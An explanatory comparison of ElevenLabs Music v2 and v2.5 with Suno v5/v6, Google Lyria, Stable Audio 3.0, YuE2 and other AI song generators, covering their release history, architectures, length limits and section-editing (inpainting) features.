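# ElevenLabs Music v2 compared with Suno and other AI music generators

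## The release of Music v2 and the generators it competes with

ElevenLabs Music v2 is a text-to-song model. A user types a description of a song, with or without lyrics, and the model returns a recording with singing and instruments. ElevenLabs, a company known for synthetic speech, released it in late May 2026. By then two younger companies, Suno and Udio, had offered similar services for about two years, and Google had also begun offering one.

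The prompt is a written description, which can be a full sentence or a list of tags. One sample prompt in Google DeepMind's *Lyria*, the product page for Google's music model, is "funk pop, electropop, hyperpop, funk bass, electric guitar, female vocal, 95 bpm". It specifies the genre, two of the instruments, a female singer and the tempo (in beats per minute), and leaves the tune and the words to the model. Users can also paste in their own lyrics. *Songs Made to Order*, an article that the teaching company DeepLearning.AI published around the time of Udio's launch, reports that Suno and Udio then produced two versions of a full-band song for each prompt, with vocals and instrumental solos.

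These generators produce finished audio, with no underlying score that the user could edit. If a user wants to change only the bridge, the model has to generate that section again and make it fit the music around it. This is harder than it may seem, which explains why ElevenLabs in May and Suno in September both featured section editing prominently in their announcements.

### What ElevenLabs announced

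ElevenLabs launched Music v2 on 26 May 2026, according to Wieduwilt in *ElevenLabs launches Music v2 with mid-track genre transitions and section-by-section composition*. Some reports give the date as 27 May.

In *Introducing Music v2*, ElevenLabs promises better vocals, instruments and arrangements in every genre. It also claims that a single song can move from opera to heavy metal and back while staying coherent, and that the vocals can handle fast rap and dense lyrics. According to the announcement, the model can also place non-musical sound effects within a track, and Wieduwilt adds voiceovers to the list.

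ElevenLabs makes two further claims about how users build songs. The first is better "inpainting", which means regenerating part of a recording while keeping the rest. The company's example is reworking the bridge without touching the chorus. Since ElevenLabs calls this an improvement, the previous model, Music v1, could presumably do some of it already. The second claim is that users can compose a song section by section, with an intro, a verse, a chorus and so on, whereas before the model generated short clips. ElevenLabs also promises that lyrics, vocals and arrangement will work more reliably in whatever language the user writes in, though the announcement doesn't list the languages.

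These are the seller's own claims, and ElevenLabs published no listening test or error rate with them. The early press coverage didn't supply one either. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs Music v2 promises opera-to-metal transitions without losing musical coherence* repeats much the same claims and adds some practical figures, such as a five-minute maximum length. The announcement uses words like "improved" and "more reliably" to compare Music v2 with the company's own earlier model, and it never mentions Suno. The idea of Music v2 as a challenger to Suno came from the coverage. Even if everything in the announcement is true, it gives no reason to think Music v2 is better than Suno.

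### One model, three products

Music v2 is available through ElevenMusic, ElevenCreative and ElevenAPI, though ElevenAPI did not have it on launch day. ElevenLabs also cut its music prices for developers and ElevenCreative customers when it launched the model.

ElevenMusic is ElevenLabs' consumer app for the web and iOS. The company's June 2026 explainer, *ElevenMusic, ElevenCreative Music, and ElevenAPI*, says users can make songs, find and remix other people's, publish the results and earn money when others listen. ElevenLabs' *What is ElevenMusic?* says existing customers need a new account and that an ElevenCreative subscription doesn't carry over.

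ElevenCreative is ElevenLabs' production suite for people who make videos, advertisements, podcasts and games. Its tools include Music, synthetic speech, dubbing and sound effects. A marketing team might generate thirty seconds of background music and place it under a voiceover on a timeline. Users can also publish tracks to a marketplace where others license them.

ElevenAPI lets developers call the model from their own software. Developers usually pay for such interfaces by use. Music v2 reached ElevenAPI about three weeks after launch, with a changelog entry of 15 June that is also titled *Introducing Music v2* and has more technical detail than the launch announcement. Developers can now submit a "composition plan", which lays a song out as a series of chunks. The names of the two chunk types, GenerationChunk and AudioRefChunk, suggest that one asks the model for new music and the other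 points to existing audio. ElevenLabs says these plans give finer control over structure and pacing than the prompts that Music v1 took. Customers can include music companies. Wieduwilt reports that a week before the launch Splice agreed to embed ElevenLabs' music models in three of its own tools.

By November the division between products had shifted slightly. *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative* (White, 2026) compares only two products and lists the API among the ways of using ElevenCreative. White, who leads growth for ElevenMusic, says ElevenMusic is for people whose goal is the song, while ElevenCreative is for people who need music to go with something else. Several features exist only in ElevenMusic, including Muse, a conversational co-writer, and Composer, which regenerates single sections and lets the user compare takes. Both date from August 2026, so reviewers who tried Music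 v2 in its first weeks had neither.

A comparison with Suno depends on which ElevenLabs product is used, because prices, features and usage rights may differ between products even when the model is the same. For example, credits bought for ElevenCreative don't work in ElevenMusic.

### Suno and the other competitors

Suno, which opened its service in late 2023, is the obvious comparison. Contrary Research's *Suno* describes it as a platform where users type a description and receive a fully produced song, and almost the same words would describe ElevenMusic. Russian-language coverage presented Music v2 as a rival to Suno v5, which dates from 2025. Suno may already have released a newer version, v5.5, by the following May. The Ukrainian outlet dev.ua, in *AI company ElevenLabs has released a music app*, presented the ElevenMusic app as a competitor to both Suno and Udio.

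Udio launched its web-based generator in 2024, with styles from barbershop to heavy metal. Record companies sued both Udio and Suno over copyright, and some of those cases have since been settled. Universal Music Group, one of the companies that sued, is now developing a music platform with Udio, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026).

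Google's competing products are the Lyria family of models and the Flow Music app. Google released Lyria 3 in the Gemini assistant and on YouTube as a generator of 30-second clips. *Gemini's Music Generator*, another DeepLearning.AI article, notes that this made such a model available to hundreds of millions of people. Developers can also call Lyria 3, and Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3* lists two models, including Lyria 3 Clip, for short clips and loops. The newest version is Lyria 3.5, which Google DeepMind advertises as generating songs of up to three minutes.

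Flow Music began outside Google as ProducerAI. In February, Roman (2026) announced in *ProducerAI* that the app was joining Google Labs, the company's home for experimental products. By early May it had been renamed, and Forsgren (2026), in *Google Flow Music and Believe bring next-gen tools to artists*, announced a partnership offering the app and the Lyria 3 Pro model to musicians who work with TuneCore or with Believe, a company that develops artists and distributes their music. Music v2 came out three weeks later, and ElevenLabs also named Believe as a licensing partner in its launch announcement.

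The remaining competitors are less familiar to most Suno users. Stability AI, best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, has Stable Audio 3.0. Earlier Stable Audio models mostly produced instrumental pieces and sound effects, so they were less comparable to a service whose selling point is singing.

Two of the other competing generators come from Chinese companies. MiniMax, based in Shanghai, also develops models for text, speech and video, so music is only a small part of its work. Mureka, the music service of the Beijing internet company Kunlun Tech, is more like Suno in that people type a prompt on a website and get a song.

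Unlike all of these, YuE2 has open weights. Anyone can download the model files and run them on their own hardware without a subscription, within the terms of the licence, though this takes some technical patience. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and their collaborators released the first YuE in 2025. It turned lyrics into whole songs.

### The new versions of September 2026

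The line-up available to reviewers in May changed less than four months later, when Suno released v6 on 9 September. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) describes three models. The flagship, v6, is for paying subscribers who know what they want and need the model to follow instructions precisely. Paying subscribers also get v6-wild, which is deliberately less predictable. The third model, v6-mini, is faster and open to everyone. Shulman, Suno's chief executive, writes that v6-mini gives better results than any other free model on any music platform, but offers no test to support this.

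All three accept audio, images and video as well as text. A user can ask in plain language for a gospel choir in the chorus, or change one word of a lyric, and keep the rest of the song. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, says in Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* that the company built v6 from the ground up. If so, findings about v5, good or bad, may not apply to v6. The launch partners were Warner Music Group, BMG and, surprisingly, Believe, which in April had blocked the distribution of music created with Suno.

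Within two days, on 10 September, ElevenLabs announced an agreement with Universal, which ElevenLabs (2026) describes as its first with a major label. The agreement is for a separate platform where fans can remix songs by artists who have chosen to take part. At the time of the announcement, the platform had no name or release date.

Music v2.5 followed on 11 September. In *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet*, Mulliner (2026) promises richer melodies, more natural-sounding instruments and more depth. The post takes about a minute to read and is much vaguer than the one for Music v2, with no specific claims about singing or languages, two of the main points in May. Mulliner announces the model only for ElevenMusic and doesn't mention ElevenCreative or the API. Music v2.5 became the default in the app, and Music v2 remained available.

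Suno, by contrast, is retiring its older models. Shulman writes that they will go as v6 rolls out and that the company will move entirely to the new generation. Suno is obliged to do this, although the blog post makes it look routine. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, reports that Suno agreed to the retirement in November 2025, when it settled its dispute with Warner. Shulman gave no date, and on 21 September Batista (2026), in *Suno v6 chega com modelo grátis e edição por texto*, still described the retirement as a future step in the migration to v6. After the September releases, anyone who wanted to repeat the comparison from May could therefore still choose Music v2 in ElevenMusic, but could use v5 only if Suno hadn't yet switched it off.

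## How a prompt becomes a full song, and how long it can be

ElevenLabs describes Music v2 by its features, and Suno's chief executive has explained his company's method only in outline. Researchers have published detailed designs for several other generators, and these designs are the best guide to how the commercial models probably work. In all of these designs, software turns the prompt and lyrics into numbers, a model generates a compressed version of the song, and a decoder expands that version into sound.

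### From text to latent frames

A short prompt leaves most of the song undecided, so some systems fill in the gaps before generating audio. In Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, a podcast interview from before v6, Shulman says that for a '90s hip-hop track about a road trip, Suno uses language models to write lyrics about the trip and expand "'90s hip hop" into a fuller set of style cues. ACE-Step 1.5, an open model from the Chinese companies ACE Studio and StepFun, works similarly. Its paper, *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026), describes a language model that turns a vague request into a plan with a tempo, key, duration and structure. Encoders then convert the description and lyrics into lists of numbers, which guide the part of the system that produces the music.

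Sound is harder to handle than text because it contains much more data. A stereo recording has two channels, so five minutes at 44,100 samples a second comes to 300 × 44,100 × 2, or about 26.5 million numbers. At 120 beats per minute, a beat lasts 22,050 samples in each channel. A model working directly on the samples would have to look back tens of thousands of samples to reach the previous beat and millions to reach the previous chorus.

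The published systems get around this with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress a recording and restore it. The compressed recording is a series of latent frames, each a short list of numbers covering a fraction of a second. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) replaces every 4,096 samples of stereo sound with one frame of 256 numbers, or about 10.76 frames a second. Five minutes of music becomes about 3,230 frames, or 827,000 numbers. That is only 32 times fewer numbers than in the original recording, but the sequence is 4,096 times shorter, which helps because a long sequence makes a long song hard to keep coherent.

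ACE-Step 1.5 and YuE2 use more frames, with fewer numbers in each. Both use 25 frames a second and 64 numbers per frame, so five minutes of music takes 7,500 frames, or 480,000 numbers.

Once the model has generated the frames, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns them into a waveform. The decoder limits how good any song can sound, however well the model composes. M-A-P, one of the research groups behind YuE2, offers two decoders. M-A-P's *YuE2-3B* recommends the one that sounds better, even though the other scores higher for musicality on benchmarks.

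### Autoregression and diffusion

An autoregressive model generates a song in order, one piece at a time, basing each piece on all the earlier ones. Sound On Sound compares this to predictive text on a phone. The pieces are usually tokens, meaning entries from a fixed list. YuE2's list has 32,768 entries, and the model picks one for every 40 milliseconds of music. The song ends when the model picks a special end token, so nobody has to set the length in advance.

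A diffusion model works on all the frames at once. It starts with random numbers in every frame and removes the noise over several passes, with the prompt as a guide. Stable Audio 3.0 and YuE2 use a variant called flow matching. In training, the researchers mix a clean frame z₀ with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

Here t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The model receives the mixture and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the clean frame to the noise. To make a new song, the software starts with pure noise and moves in the opposite direction.

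Suppose one number in the clean frame is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. At t = 0.5 the mixture is 0.2 and the direction is −1.2, so subtracting half the direction gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the clean value. Real predictions are less exact because many different songs could fit the same noise and prompt, so the software has to take several smaller steps. Gong and colleagues cut the number of steps from 50 to 8, and ACE-Step 1.5 can then produce a four-minute track in about a second on an A100, a data-centre chip.

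Diffusion models need the length before they start generating. Earlier audio diffusion models typically generated their maximum length every time and filled the unused part with silence. Evans and colleagues instead give Stable Audio 3.0 the requested duration and a matching number of frames, so a two-second drum sound takes less computation than a full track.

Shulman thinks the choice of method affects the music too. In Amplify Partners' *How to Build AI That Creates Music, with Suno CEO, Mikey Shulman* (2025), he gives a self-described "cartoon version" in which autoregression might make beautiful music that sounds poorly recorded, while diffusion makes great-sounding elevator music. He admits that the theory behind this isn't well developed, and he is defending his own company's choice. Still, many recent research systems appear designed to combine the strengths of both methods. ACE-Step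 1.5 and YuE2 each use autoregression to plan the music and then diffusion or flow matching to produce the sound.

### What Suno, Google and ElevenLabs have disclosed

According to Sequoia Capital, Suno chose autoregression because it prioritized full songs over crisp clips. Shulman says in the interview that Suno compresses audio very heavily and that its models are fairly small. Suno doesn't build in any music theory, such as a list of instruments or the twelve tones of Western music, because Shulman believes the models would then never produce anything else.

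Shulman's remarks are better evidence about v5 than about v6, which Suno says it built from the ground up. They also don't establish how Suno turns its tokens into sound. A final diffusion stage, as in YuE2, would be consistent with them.

Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), the model card for Lyria 3 and later versions, describes the architecture as latent diffusion applied to "temporal audio latents", another term for latent frames.

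ElevenLabs has disclosed the least. Its current documentation, *Eleven Music*, covers features, file formats and limits, but not how the model works. Music v2 very probably compresses audio into frames or tokens, since all the published systems generate full songs that way. It could be autoregressive, a diffusion model or a mixture. Its ability to regenerate a single section doesn't show which it is, because Stable Audio 3.0 does this with diffusion and Suno also offers it.

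### Why long songs drift

Most of these models are transformers, which relate each position in a sequence to the others. At 25 frames a second, a 30-second clip has 750 frames and about 560,000 pairs of frames. A five-minute song has ten times as many frames but a hundred times as many pairs, about 56 million. More computing power can handle some of that increase, but it helps less with keeping the music consistent. A final chorus has to match a first chorus thousands of frames earlier, and the singer has to keep the same voice throughout. A training recording contains thousands of examples of how one moment follows another, but only a few of how a last chorus relates to a first.

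In ACE-Step 1.5, half of the layers use only nearby frames, to get details such as drum hits right, and the other half use frames from the whole song, to keep the rhythm and melody consistent.

Autoregressive models are trained to continue real recordings, but when they generate a song they continue their own output, including any mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that one token in 10,000 causes an error from which the song never recovers. At 25 tokens a second, a 30-second clip would avoid such an error about 93% of the time, and a five-minute song only about 47%. Real models can often recover, but a flaw too rare to notice in short clips can still spoil a long song. Continuing earlier output can also trap a model in repetition, because another bar like the last one is usually a likely continuation.

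The singer may also skip a line of the lyrics, or reach the second verse while the music is still in the chorus. *YuE*, which describes the first YuE model, addresses this by conditioning the model on the song's structure step by step. The model also predicts the voice and the accompaniment as separate tracks, and can generate up to five minutes of music.

Suno's *v6 FAQ* recommends Max Mode, an option that uses more credits, for songs longer than two minutes and for keeping the vocals and style consistent through a whole track. This suggests that songs made in standard mode can still lose consistency as they get longer. The eight-minute maximum is therefore a poor guide to how long a song will stay good.

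### How YuE2 writes a score first

YuE2's developers tackle the loss of structure by having the model write the song down before it produces any audio. They call this symbolic planning and describe it in *YuE2* (2026). The model takes a style description and lyrics, and goes through these stages:

1. It writes a score in ABC, a notation that uses ordinary letters and symbols. The score gives the tempo, metre, key, sections and chords, along with melodies for the voice and instruments. A musician can read it and change it.
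2. It generates music tokens, 25 for each second of the song. These fill in musical detail that would be awkward to write in a score.
3. It generates the latent frames by flow matching. Every frame can draw on the whole score, all the tokens, and the frames before and after it.
4. A separate decoder turns the frames into stereo sound at 48,000 samples a second.

The first two stages are autoregressive. *Music Circuit* (2026), a study of how style works inside large music models, reports that YuE2's style tags can affect the score, the tokens and the sound, so a word like "jazz" may change the chords as well as the instruments.

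Planning probably helps because a score is compact. Thirty seconds of audio takes 750 tokens, but its score takes only a few lines of ABC, so the first chorus is much closer to the last one in the model's sequence. Ordinary recordings don't come with scores, so the researchers built a transcription program, SheetSage2, to produce them. They trained YuE2 on about 346,000 hours of music, and any regular mistakes in the transcriptions will have become part of the training data.

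The finished audio follows the score. The researchers transcribed the generated songs, had music experts correct the transcriptions, and compared them with the scores. The melodies scored 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. When each score was compared with a recording made from a different score for the same prompt, the figure fell to 0.22. Form, meaning the order and content of the sections, matched less well, at 0.78, which is a little disappointing for a method meant to improve structure.

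Experts also preferred songs made with a score. They heard pairs of songs that the same model had made from the same prompts, with and without a score. They favoured the song with a score in 49.3% of judgements and the one without in 34.6%, and the rest were ties. In one pair, the verse made without a score repeats the notes B-D-E-E four times, while the verse made with one varies its pattern, which returns an octave higher in the chorus. The researchers chose that example, so the listening test is better evidence. The test didn't vary song length, so it can't show whether a score helps more as songs get longer.

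YuE2 takes almost the opposite approach to Suno by starting from written notes. Shulman would presumably object that such a model can only write tunes that fit the notation. This is partly true of the melody, but the later stages allow bent notes and unusual sounds, and users can switch the planning off. The listening test suggests that the score helps more than it restricts for the songs people usually ask for.

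YuE2 also runs reasonably fast on a home computer with an expensive graphics card. On an RTX 4090, a consumer card with 24 GB of memory, M-A-P measured an average of 71 seconds to generate a 215-second song, about a third of its playing time. Without the score, a 197-second song took 58 seconds, so planning adds roughly 12% to the generation time per second of music. The decoder takes only about 3.5 seconds of the total, according to M-A-P's *YuE2-Vae-legacy*. In 2025, the first YuE needed around 360 seconds on the same card for a 30-second clip, according to heise online's *Open source music generator "YuE" creates songs offline from song lyrics*. YuE2 is about 36 times faster per second of music.

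### Maximum lengths in May and December 2026

The limits below come from the makers, and the dates show when each one applied. Extension means adding more music to the end of a generated song.

| Model | Date | Longest single generation | Longer by extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music v1 | October 2025 | 5 minutes | No figure given |
| Music v2 | June 2026 | 5 minutes | No figure given |
| Music v2.5 | December 2026 | 5 minutes | No figure given |
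| Suno v5 | May 2026 | 8 minutes | Yes, no total given |
| Suno v6, v6-wild and v6-mini | December 2026 | 8 minutes | Yes, no total given |
| Lyria 3 | February 2026 | 30 seconds | No figure given |
| Lyria 3 Pro | May 2026 | About 3 minutes | No figure given |
| Lyria 3.5 | December 2026 | 3 minutes | No figure given |
| Stable Audio 3.0, small | May 2026 | 2 minutes | Yes, no total given |
| Stable Audio 3.0, medium and large | May 2026 | 6 minutes 20 seconds | Yes, no total given |
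| MiniMax Music 3.0 | December 2026 | 5 minutes | No figure given |
| Udio | December 2026 | No confirmed figure | Yes, since 2024 |

Music v2 kept Music v1's five-minute maximum. An October 2025 edition of ElevenLabs' *Eleven Music* gave a range of 10 seconds to five minutes for Music v1, and by June 2026 ElevenLabs had lowered the minimum to three seconds. The launch announcement is therefore a little odd in contrasting songs built section by section with the short clips of before. Music v1 could already produce a long song, so Music v2's improvement was in how users put one together. Music v2.5 has the same limits and is now available through the API as well as the app. ElevenLabs will remove Music v1 on 31 January 2027.

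Suno's maximum song length was three minutes longer than Music v2's when Music v2 came out, and it still is. Suno's model timeline lists a maximum of 1 minute 20 seconds for Suno v2 in autumn 2023, four minutes for v3.5 in summer 2024 and eight minutes for v4.5 in May 2025. The limit has not risen since. Suno's *Making Music*, the help index in use in May 2026, gives eight minutes before extending, and Suno's *How long will my song be?* gives the same figure for all three v6 models. Users can add to the end of a song with the Extend feature. Suno has since retired every model before v6.

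Google started with 30-second clips in Lyria 3. *Build with Lyria 3, our newest music generation model* gives a length of about three minutes for Lyria 3 Pro. Google DeepMind advertises the same maximum for Lyria 3.5, but Google's developer guide, *Generate music with Lyria 3.5*, gives only "a couple of minutes". Developers can request a length in the prompt or use timestamps to specify when things should happen. Lyria 3.5 reached the Gemini app on 4 September, according to Android Authority's *Gemini hands Lyria 3.5 the mic* (2026), and users there choose between short and long tracks.

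Stable Audio 3.0 has the longest limit after Suno's, though like its predecessors it is meant for instrumental music and sound effects. Its maximum is 6 minutes 20 seconds, probably because the developers chose a round number of frames. At 4,096 samples per frame, 4,096 frames last 380.4 seconds. YuE2 has a similar limit. Its training sequences have 24,576 positions, and each second of music takes up 25 tokens and 25 frames, so about eight minutes of music would fill a sequence and leave no room for the lyrics and the score.

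Like ElevenLabs, MiniMax can create a complete five-minute song in one generation. Udio is harder to compare. *From Clip to Composition*, a 2024 DeepLearning.AI article, covers the feature that let users extend existing recordings and notes that Udio had shared few details about how it built its model.

ElevenLabs and Suno can both generate a three- or four-minute pop song in one pass, but Lyria 3.5 may reach its length limit before the song ends. Suno can also generate a seven-minute progressive rock track in one pass, while a user of Music v2 or v2.5 would have to generate it in at least two parts and join them.

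## Changing one section of a song and keeping the rest

A generated song is one recording with the voice and instruments mixed together, so a new line of lyrics needs new backing music as well as new singing. Suno's *Can I change the voice or lyrics in my song?* warns that this "isn't as easy as it sounds". Most services now make such changes by inpainting, which regenerates the full mix for the chosen section.

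### How inpainting works

In a diffusion model, the process has three steps:

1. The user marks a stretch of the song, such as the bridge. The software converts the song into latent frames and makes a mask, which has a 1 for every frame to keep and a 0 for every frame to replace. At 25 frames a second, a 20-second bridge has 500 zeros.
2. The software fills the marked frames with random noise, and the model removes it in steps. The lyrics and style description guide the model as usual, but so do the kept frames before and after the gap.
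3. The decoder turns the new frames into sound, and the software joins them to the old recording. A short crossfade, with one fading out as the other fades in, can hide small mismatches.

An autoregressive model normally has access only to earlier music, so its developers have to supply the music after the section being replaced as an extra input.

Some developers train their models to fill in missing sections. Evans and colleagues hid random stretches of recordings from Stable Audio 3.0 during training and gave it the remaining audio, along with a mask marking what was hidden. Continuing a song works the same way, with the masked stretch at the end. Gong and colleagues also used masks to train ACE-Step 1.5, which can generate vocals.

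It is also possible to steer a model that had no such training. Turland, Moliner and Välimäki (2026), in *Music Inpainting With Similarity-Guided Latent Diffusion*, start from an existing method of this kind. At each step the model has a rough guess, X̂, at the finished frames. The software compares it with the original recording, Y, and adjusts the noisy frames to reduce the error:

‖M(Y − X̂)‖²

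The mask M is zero throughout the gap, so nothing in the gap counts towards the error. The new music is guided only indirectly, through what the model has learned about how frames relate to each other. Turland and colleagues say this becomes less reliable for gaps longer than 0.3 seconds, and a 20-second bridge is more than 60 times that length.

Their improvement is to borrow from elsewhere in the song. The software looks for a passage, X̃, whose surroundings resemble those of the gap, and adds a second term to the error:

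‖M(Y − X̂)‖² / σ₁² + ‖(1 − M)(X̃ − X̂)‖² / σ₂²

The factor 1 − M selects the gap, and a smaller σ gives its term more weight. The model still generates the missing music, but a target now guides the generation.

### Where it goes wrong

Turland and colleagues call the main problem "identity drift". The new section sounds smooth and plausible, but its melody or rhythm no longer belongs to the song. The singer, key and tempo can also drift, because the model may have to infer them from the surrounding audio. Drift is often worse than a rough join, which an editor can usually repair.

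Turland and colleagues tested their method by removing five seconds from each of 500 excerpts and having ACE-Step 1.5 fill the gaps without a prompt or lyrics. They then measured how much the sound around the joins differed from the original. This error was 1.98 with ordinary steering and 1.70 with guidance from several similar passages. Pasting the best-matching passage straight into the gap gave 2.84, so even in repetitive music a copy doesn't necessarily fit. ACE-Step's own inpainting did almost as badly, at 2.82, but the researchers think the 15-second excerpts were too short for a model trained on full songs.

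In a listening test with 23 volunteers, the guided versions generally did better than the unguided ones, though the results varied a lot between songs. In the metal and electro-rock excerpts, the pasted passage already sounded very good. In reggae and pop, where the match was weaker, guidance from several passages was significantly better than pasting. Bridges are probably hard for this method, since a bridge is often the only section a song doesn't repeat.

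*MuseControlLite* (2025) measures a join another way, using a novelty curve, V, which rises wherever the music changes abruptly. It calculates V₋₁ − 2V₀ + V₊₁, where V₀ is the value at the join, and V₋₁ and V₊₁ are the values just before and after it. Values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2 give −1.4, which indicates a rough join, while a flat curve gives 0.

Inpainting can also replace more than the user wants. Someone who only wants new words gets a new performance, and possibly a new tune. *SongCraft* (Liu, Nagaraja et al., 2026), a paper from Meta, points out that users have to mark the boundaries themselves and that the method is poorly suited to changes to a whole song, such as replacing the singer.

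Another approach is to describe the song by the timing of each word, the sung notes, the chords, the singer's voice, and an extra code for whatever these leave out. A model learns to rebuild the recording from that description. To edit the song, the user changes one item, such as the words, and the model rebuilds it with the same voice and melody. It is hard to decide how much the extra code should hold, because more detail brings the result closer to the original but makes the song harder to edit.

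### ElevenLabs: section plans and Composer

In May, users of ElevenMusic and ElevenCreative could select part of a track and regenerate it with Music v2, but developers had to wait until June.

ElevenLabs added section plans to its API in August 2025, before Music v2. In the earlier format, which ElevenLabs still documented in early June 2026, a developer set styles for the whole song and then listed sections with their own styles, lyrics and durations. The Music v2 format mainly adds the ability to mix new sections with pieces of an existing recording.

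According to ElevenLabs' *Composition plans*, a plan can have up to 30 chunks. Each new chunk lasts between three seconds and two minutes and can list up to 50 styles to include and 50 to avoid. The styles must be in English, but the lyrics can be in other languages. The lyrics go in a text field, with section names in square brackets and short cues, such as a guitar solo, in curly brackets. ElevenLabs advises putting at least six or seven styles in the early chunks, because the first chunk sets the tone and genre of the whole song.

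The same guide lists a maximum total length of ten minutes, twice the limit in ElevenLabs' general documentation. If the higher figure is right, a developer could get a seven-minute track from one API request.

ElevenLabs' *Music inpainting* describes two more editing controls. Context adherence has three levels and sets how closely a new chunk follows the chunks around it. The default is high, which ElevenLabs recommends for smooth transitions between old and new audio. A developer can also supply up to 30 seconds of a stored song, either generated by the model or uploaded, as a reference, and choose from four levels how closely the new chunk should follow it.

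These plans work at least in simple cases. In *I Tried Out the New Ability to Generate Audio Data*, a post on the developer blog of the Japanese company Classmethod, Nishimura (2026) requested a J-pop song with five sections totalling 32 seconds and received a file of 32.04 seconds. He also requested a 45-second orchestral piece and received a file of 45.02 seconds. He reported only the total lengths, so the figures don't show whether each section began on time. He didn't try editing an existing song.

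Composer, which arrived on 25 August, made section editing much more accessible in ElevenMusic. Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs adds section-by-section song editing to ElevenMusic* describes it as a dedicated editor for something Music v2 could already partly do. ElevenLabs says in *Composer* that users can change the lyrics, style, tempo, energy, instruments, key or length of one section and regenerate it without affecting the rest. They can also compare takes, swap sections, double a chorus or extend an ending.

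### Suno: from Replace Section to v6

Suno had section replacement well before Music v2. Suno's *Replace Section* (2024) introduced the feature for paying subscribers, who could select between 10 and 30 seconds of a song and change the lyrics or add an instrumental break. Suno's *Can I replace a section of a song?* explains that the model makes two versions of the section, and Suno then creates a new full song with the one the user picks.

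By the v5 period, this had grown into the Song Editor. According to Suno's *How to Use*, users highlight a region, describe a change or edit the words, and then listen to alternatives. They can drag the boundary between the old and new audio to improve the join, for example when a good new section starts slightly too early. They can also move sections or insert one with a chosen number of beats. In a March 2026 user guide, *Song Editor in Suno v5*, Whittaker recommends using the editor instead of regenerating the whole song each time one section fails.

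Suno Studio, launched in September 2025, is a multitrack editor, so users can work on the drums or the voice separately. The company's press release, *Suno introduces Suno Studio*, lists controls for tempo, volume and pitch, and the ability to generate new versions of individual stems (the separated parts of a recording) that fit the existing audio. Studio 2.0 followed on 13 August 2026. *Introducing Studio 2.0* (Phipps, 2026) announced better stem separation, a chat bar in beta, and support for MIDI, a standard format that stores notes as data. Users can edit a melody note by note and then give it to the model as a prompt for new audio. ElevenLabs' announcement of Composer describes nothing comparable.

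Suno v6 introduced plain-language edits in September, so users no longer have to mark anything on a waveform. Suno says they don't need to know which tool to use, because the model works out the steps. In the announcement, Suno doesn't explain how v6 changes a single word or how much of the surrounding music it regenerates.

Suno had already offered section replacement for almost two years before v6, but users can now change a section without selecting it first. DataNorth's *Suno launches v6, v6-wild and v6-mini* overstates this change by presenting it as a break with earlier models that mostly left users to regenerate the whole track.

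### Google Flow Music and Udio

Google announced section replacement and extension for Flow Music when it renamed the app in spring 2026. One of its examples, quoted by 9to5Google, was replacing several choruses at once, which helps because choruses regenerated separately may no longer match. On 19 May, a week before Music v2 came out, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that users would be able to edit the lyrics or a specific sound within a section. Lyria 3.5 later added Selective Section Painting, according to The Decoder's *Google's Lyria 3.5 music model now lets users edit individual track sections*.

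Udio has separate options for replacing a section and editing lyrics. In Udio's *Edit Your Song Music and Lyrics*, the user highlights an area, changes the prompt or the words, and can include the original prompt.

### A new bridge for a three-minute song

Suppose a three-minute song runs at 92 beats per minute with four beats to a bar. The bridge starts at exactly 2:00 and lasts eight bars, which is 32 beats, or 20.87 seconds (32 × 60 ÷ 92). The songwriter wants to change the bridge's words and keep the final chorus as it is.

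With ElevenLabs' API, the developer first stores the song and then sends a plan with three chunks:

| Part of the song | Audio | Time | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything before the bridge | Kept | 0 to 120,000 ms | None |
| Bridge | New | 20,870 ms long | New words, styles, high context adherence, old bridge as reference |
| Final chorus and ending | Kept | 140,870 to 180,000 ms | None |

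If the developer rounded the length to 20 seconds, the chorus would come in 0.87 seconds early, or about one and a third beats. In Composer, the songwriter would instead choose the bridge, rewrite its lyrics, generate a few takes and keep the best.

In Suno's Song Editor, the songwriter highlights the bridge, chooses Edit Lyrics, types the new words and clicks Replace Section. After picking a version, they can drag the boundaries until the chorus comes in cleanly. This was possible with v5 in May. With v6, they can instead write a sentence asking the model to use the new words and leave everything else alone.

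If the new words have many more syllables than the old ones, the singing will probably sound rushed, or words will go missing. A developer using ElevenLabs can lengthen the bridge by whole bars of about 2,609 milliseconds each. A Suno user can remove the old bridge and insert a longer section.

The tune may change as well. Using the old bridge as a reference should help, but ElevenLabs promises only that the result will stay close to the reference's "musical characteristics". A very strong setting might also carry over traces of the old words, so it's worth trying more than one setting.

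If the new section ends exactly on the bar line before a chorus, the model may also replace the chorus's first word, because singers often start it slightly early. Ending the section just before that word avoids the problem. Both Suno's Song Editor and ElevenLabs' plans allow this, though Suno users can do it by ear.

Suno has retired v5, so a new bridge added to a v5 song comes from a v6 model, and its voice may not match the one in the original chorus. ElevenLabs lets developers use either Music v2 or v2.5 for inpainting, so they can edit a song with the same model that made it.

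When only the bridge should change, marking it by hand seems safer than describing it. ElevenLabs says kept chunks go into the new song unchanged, and the user sets the boundaries in the Song Editor. A plain-language request is quicker, but the model has to identify where the bridge starts and ends.

### From opera to heavy metal and back

ElevenLabs offered no measurements at launch to support its claim about changing genre within a song. Nishimura used the model, but each of his pieces stayed within one style, so his results are not evidence for or against the claim.

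ElevenLabs' documentation suggests that a song that moves from opera to metal and back may take some work. The first chunk sets the genre for the whole song, and the default setting keeps each chunk consistent with its neighbours, which makes a sudden change to metal harder. A developer would probably have to give the middle chunk its own metal styles and lower its context adherence, which would reduce continuity somewhat. The safest way to return to opera might be to store the opening and use it as a reference for the last section.

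Testing the claim properly would require listeners to judge whether each section belongs to the requested genre and whether the track still sounds like one song. They would also have to hear Suno's attempts at the same requests, without knowing which model made which track. The smoothness measure from *MuseControlLite* could not replace them, because it would penalize the abrupt change that a successful switch of genre is supposed to produce.

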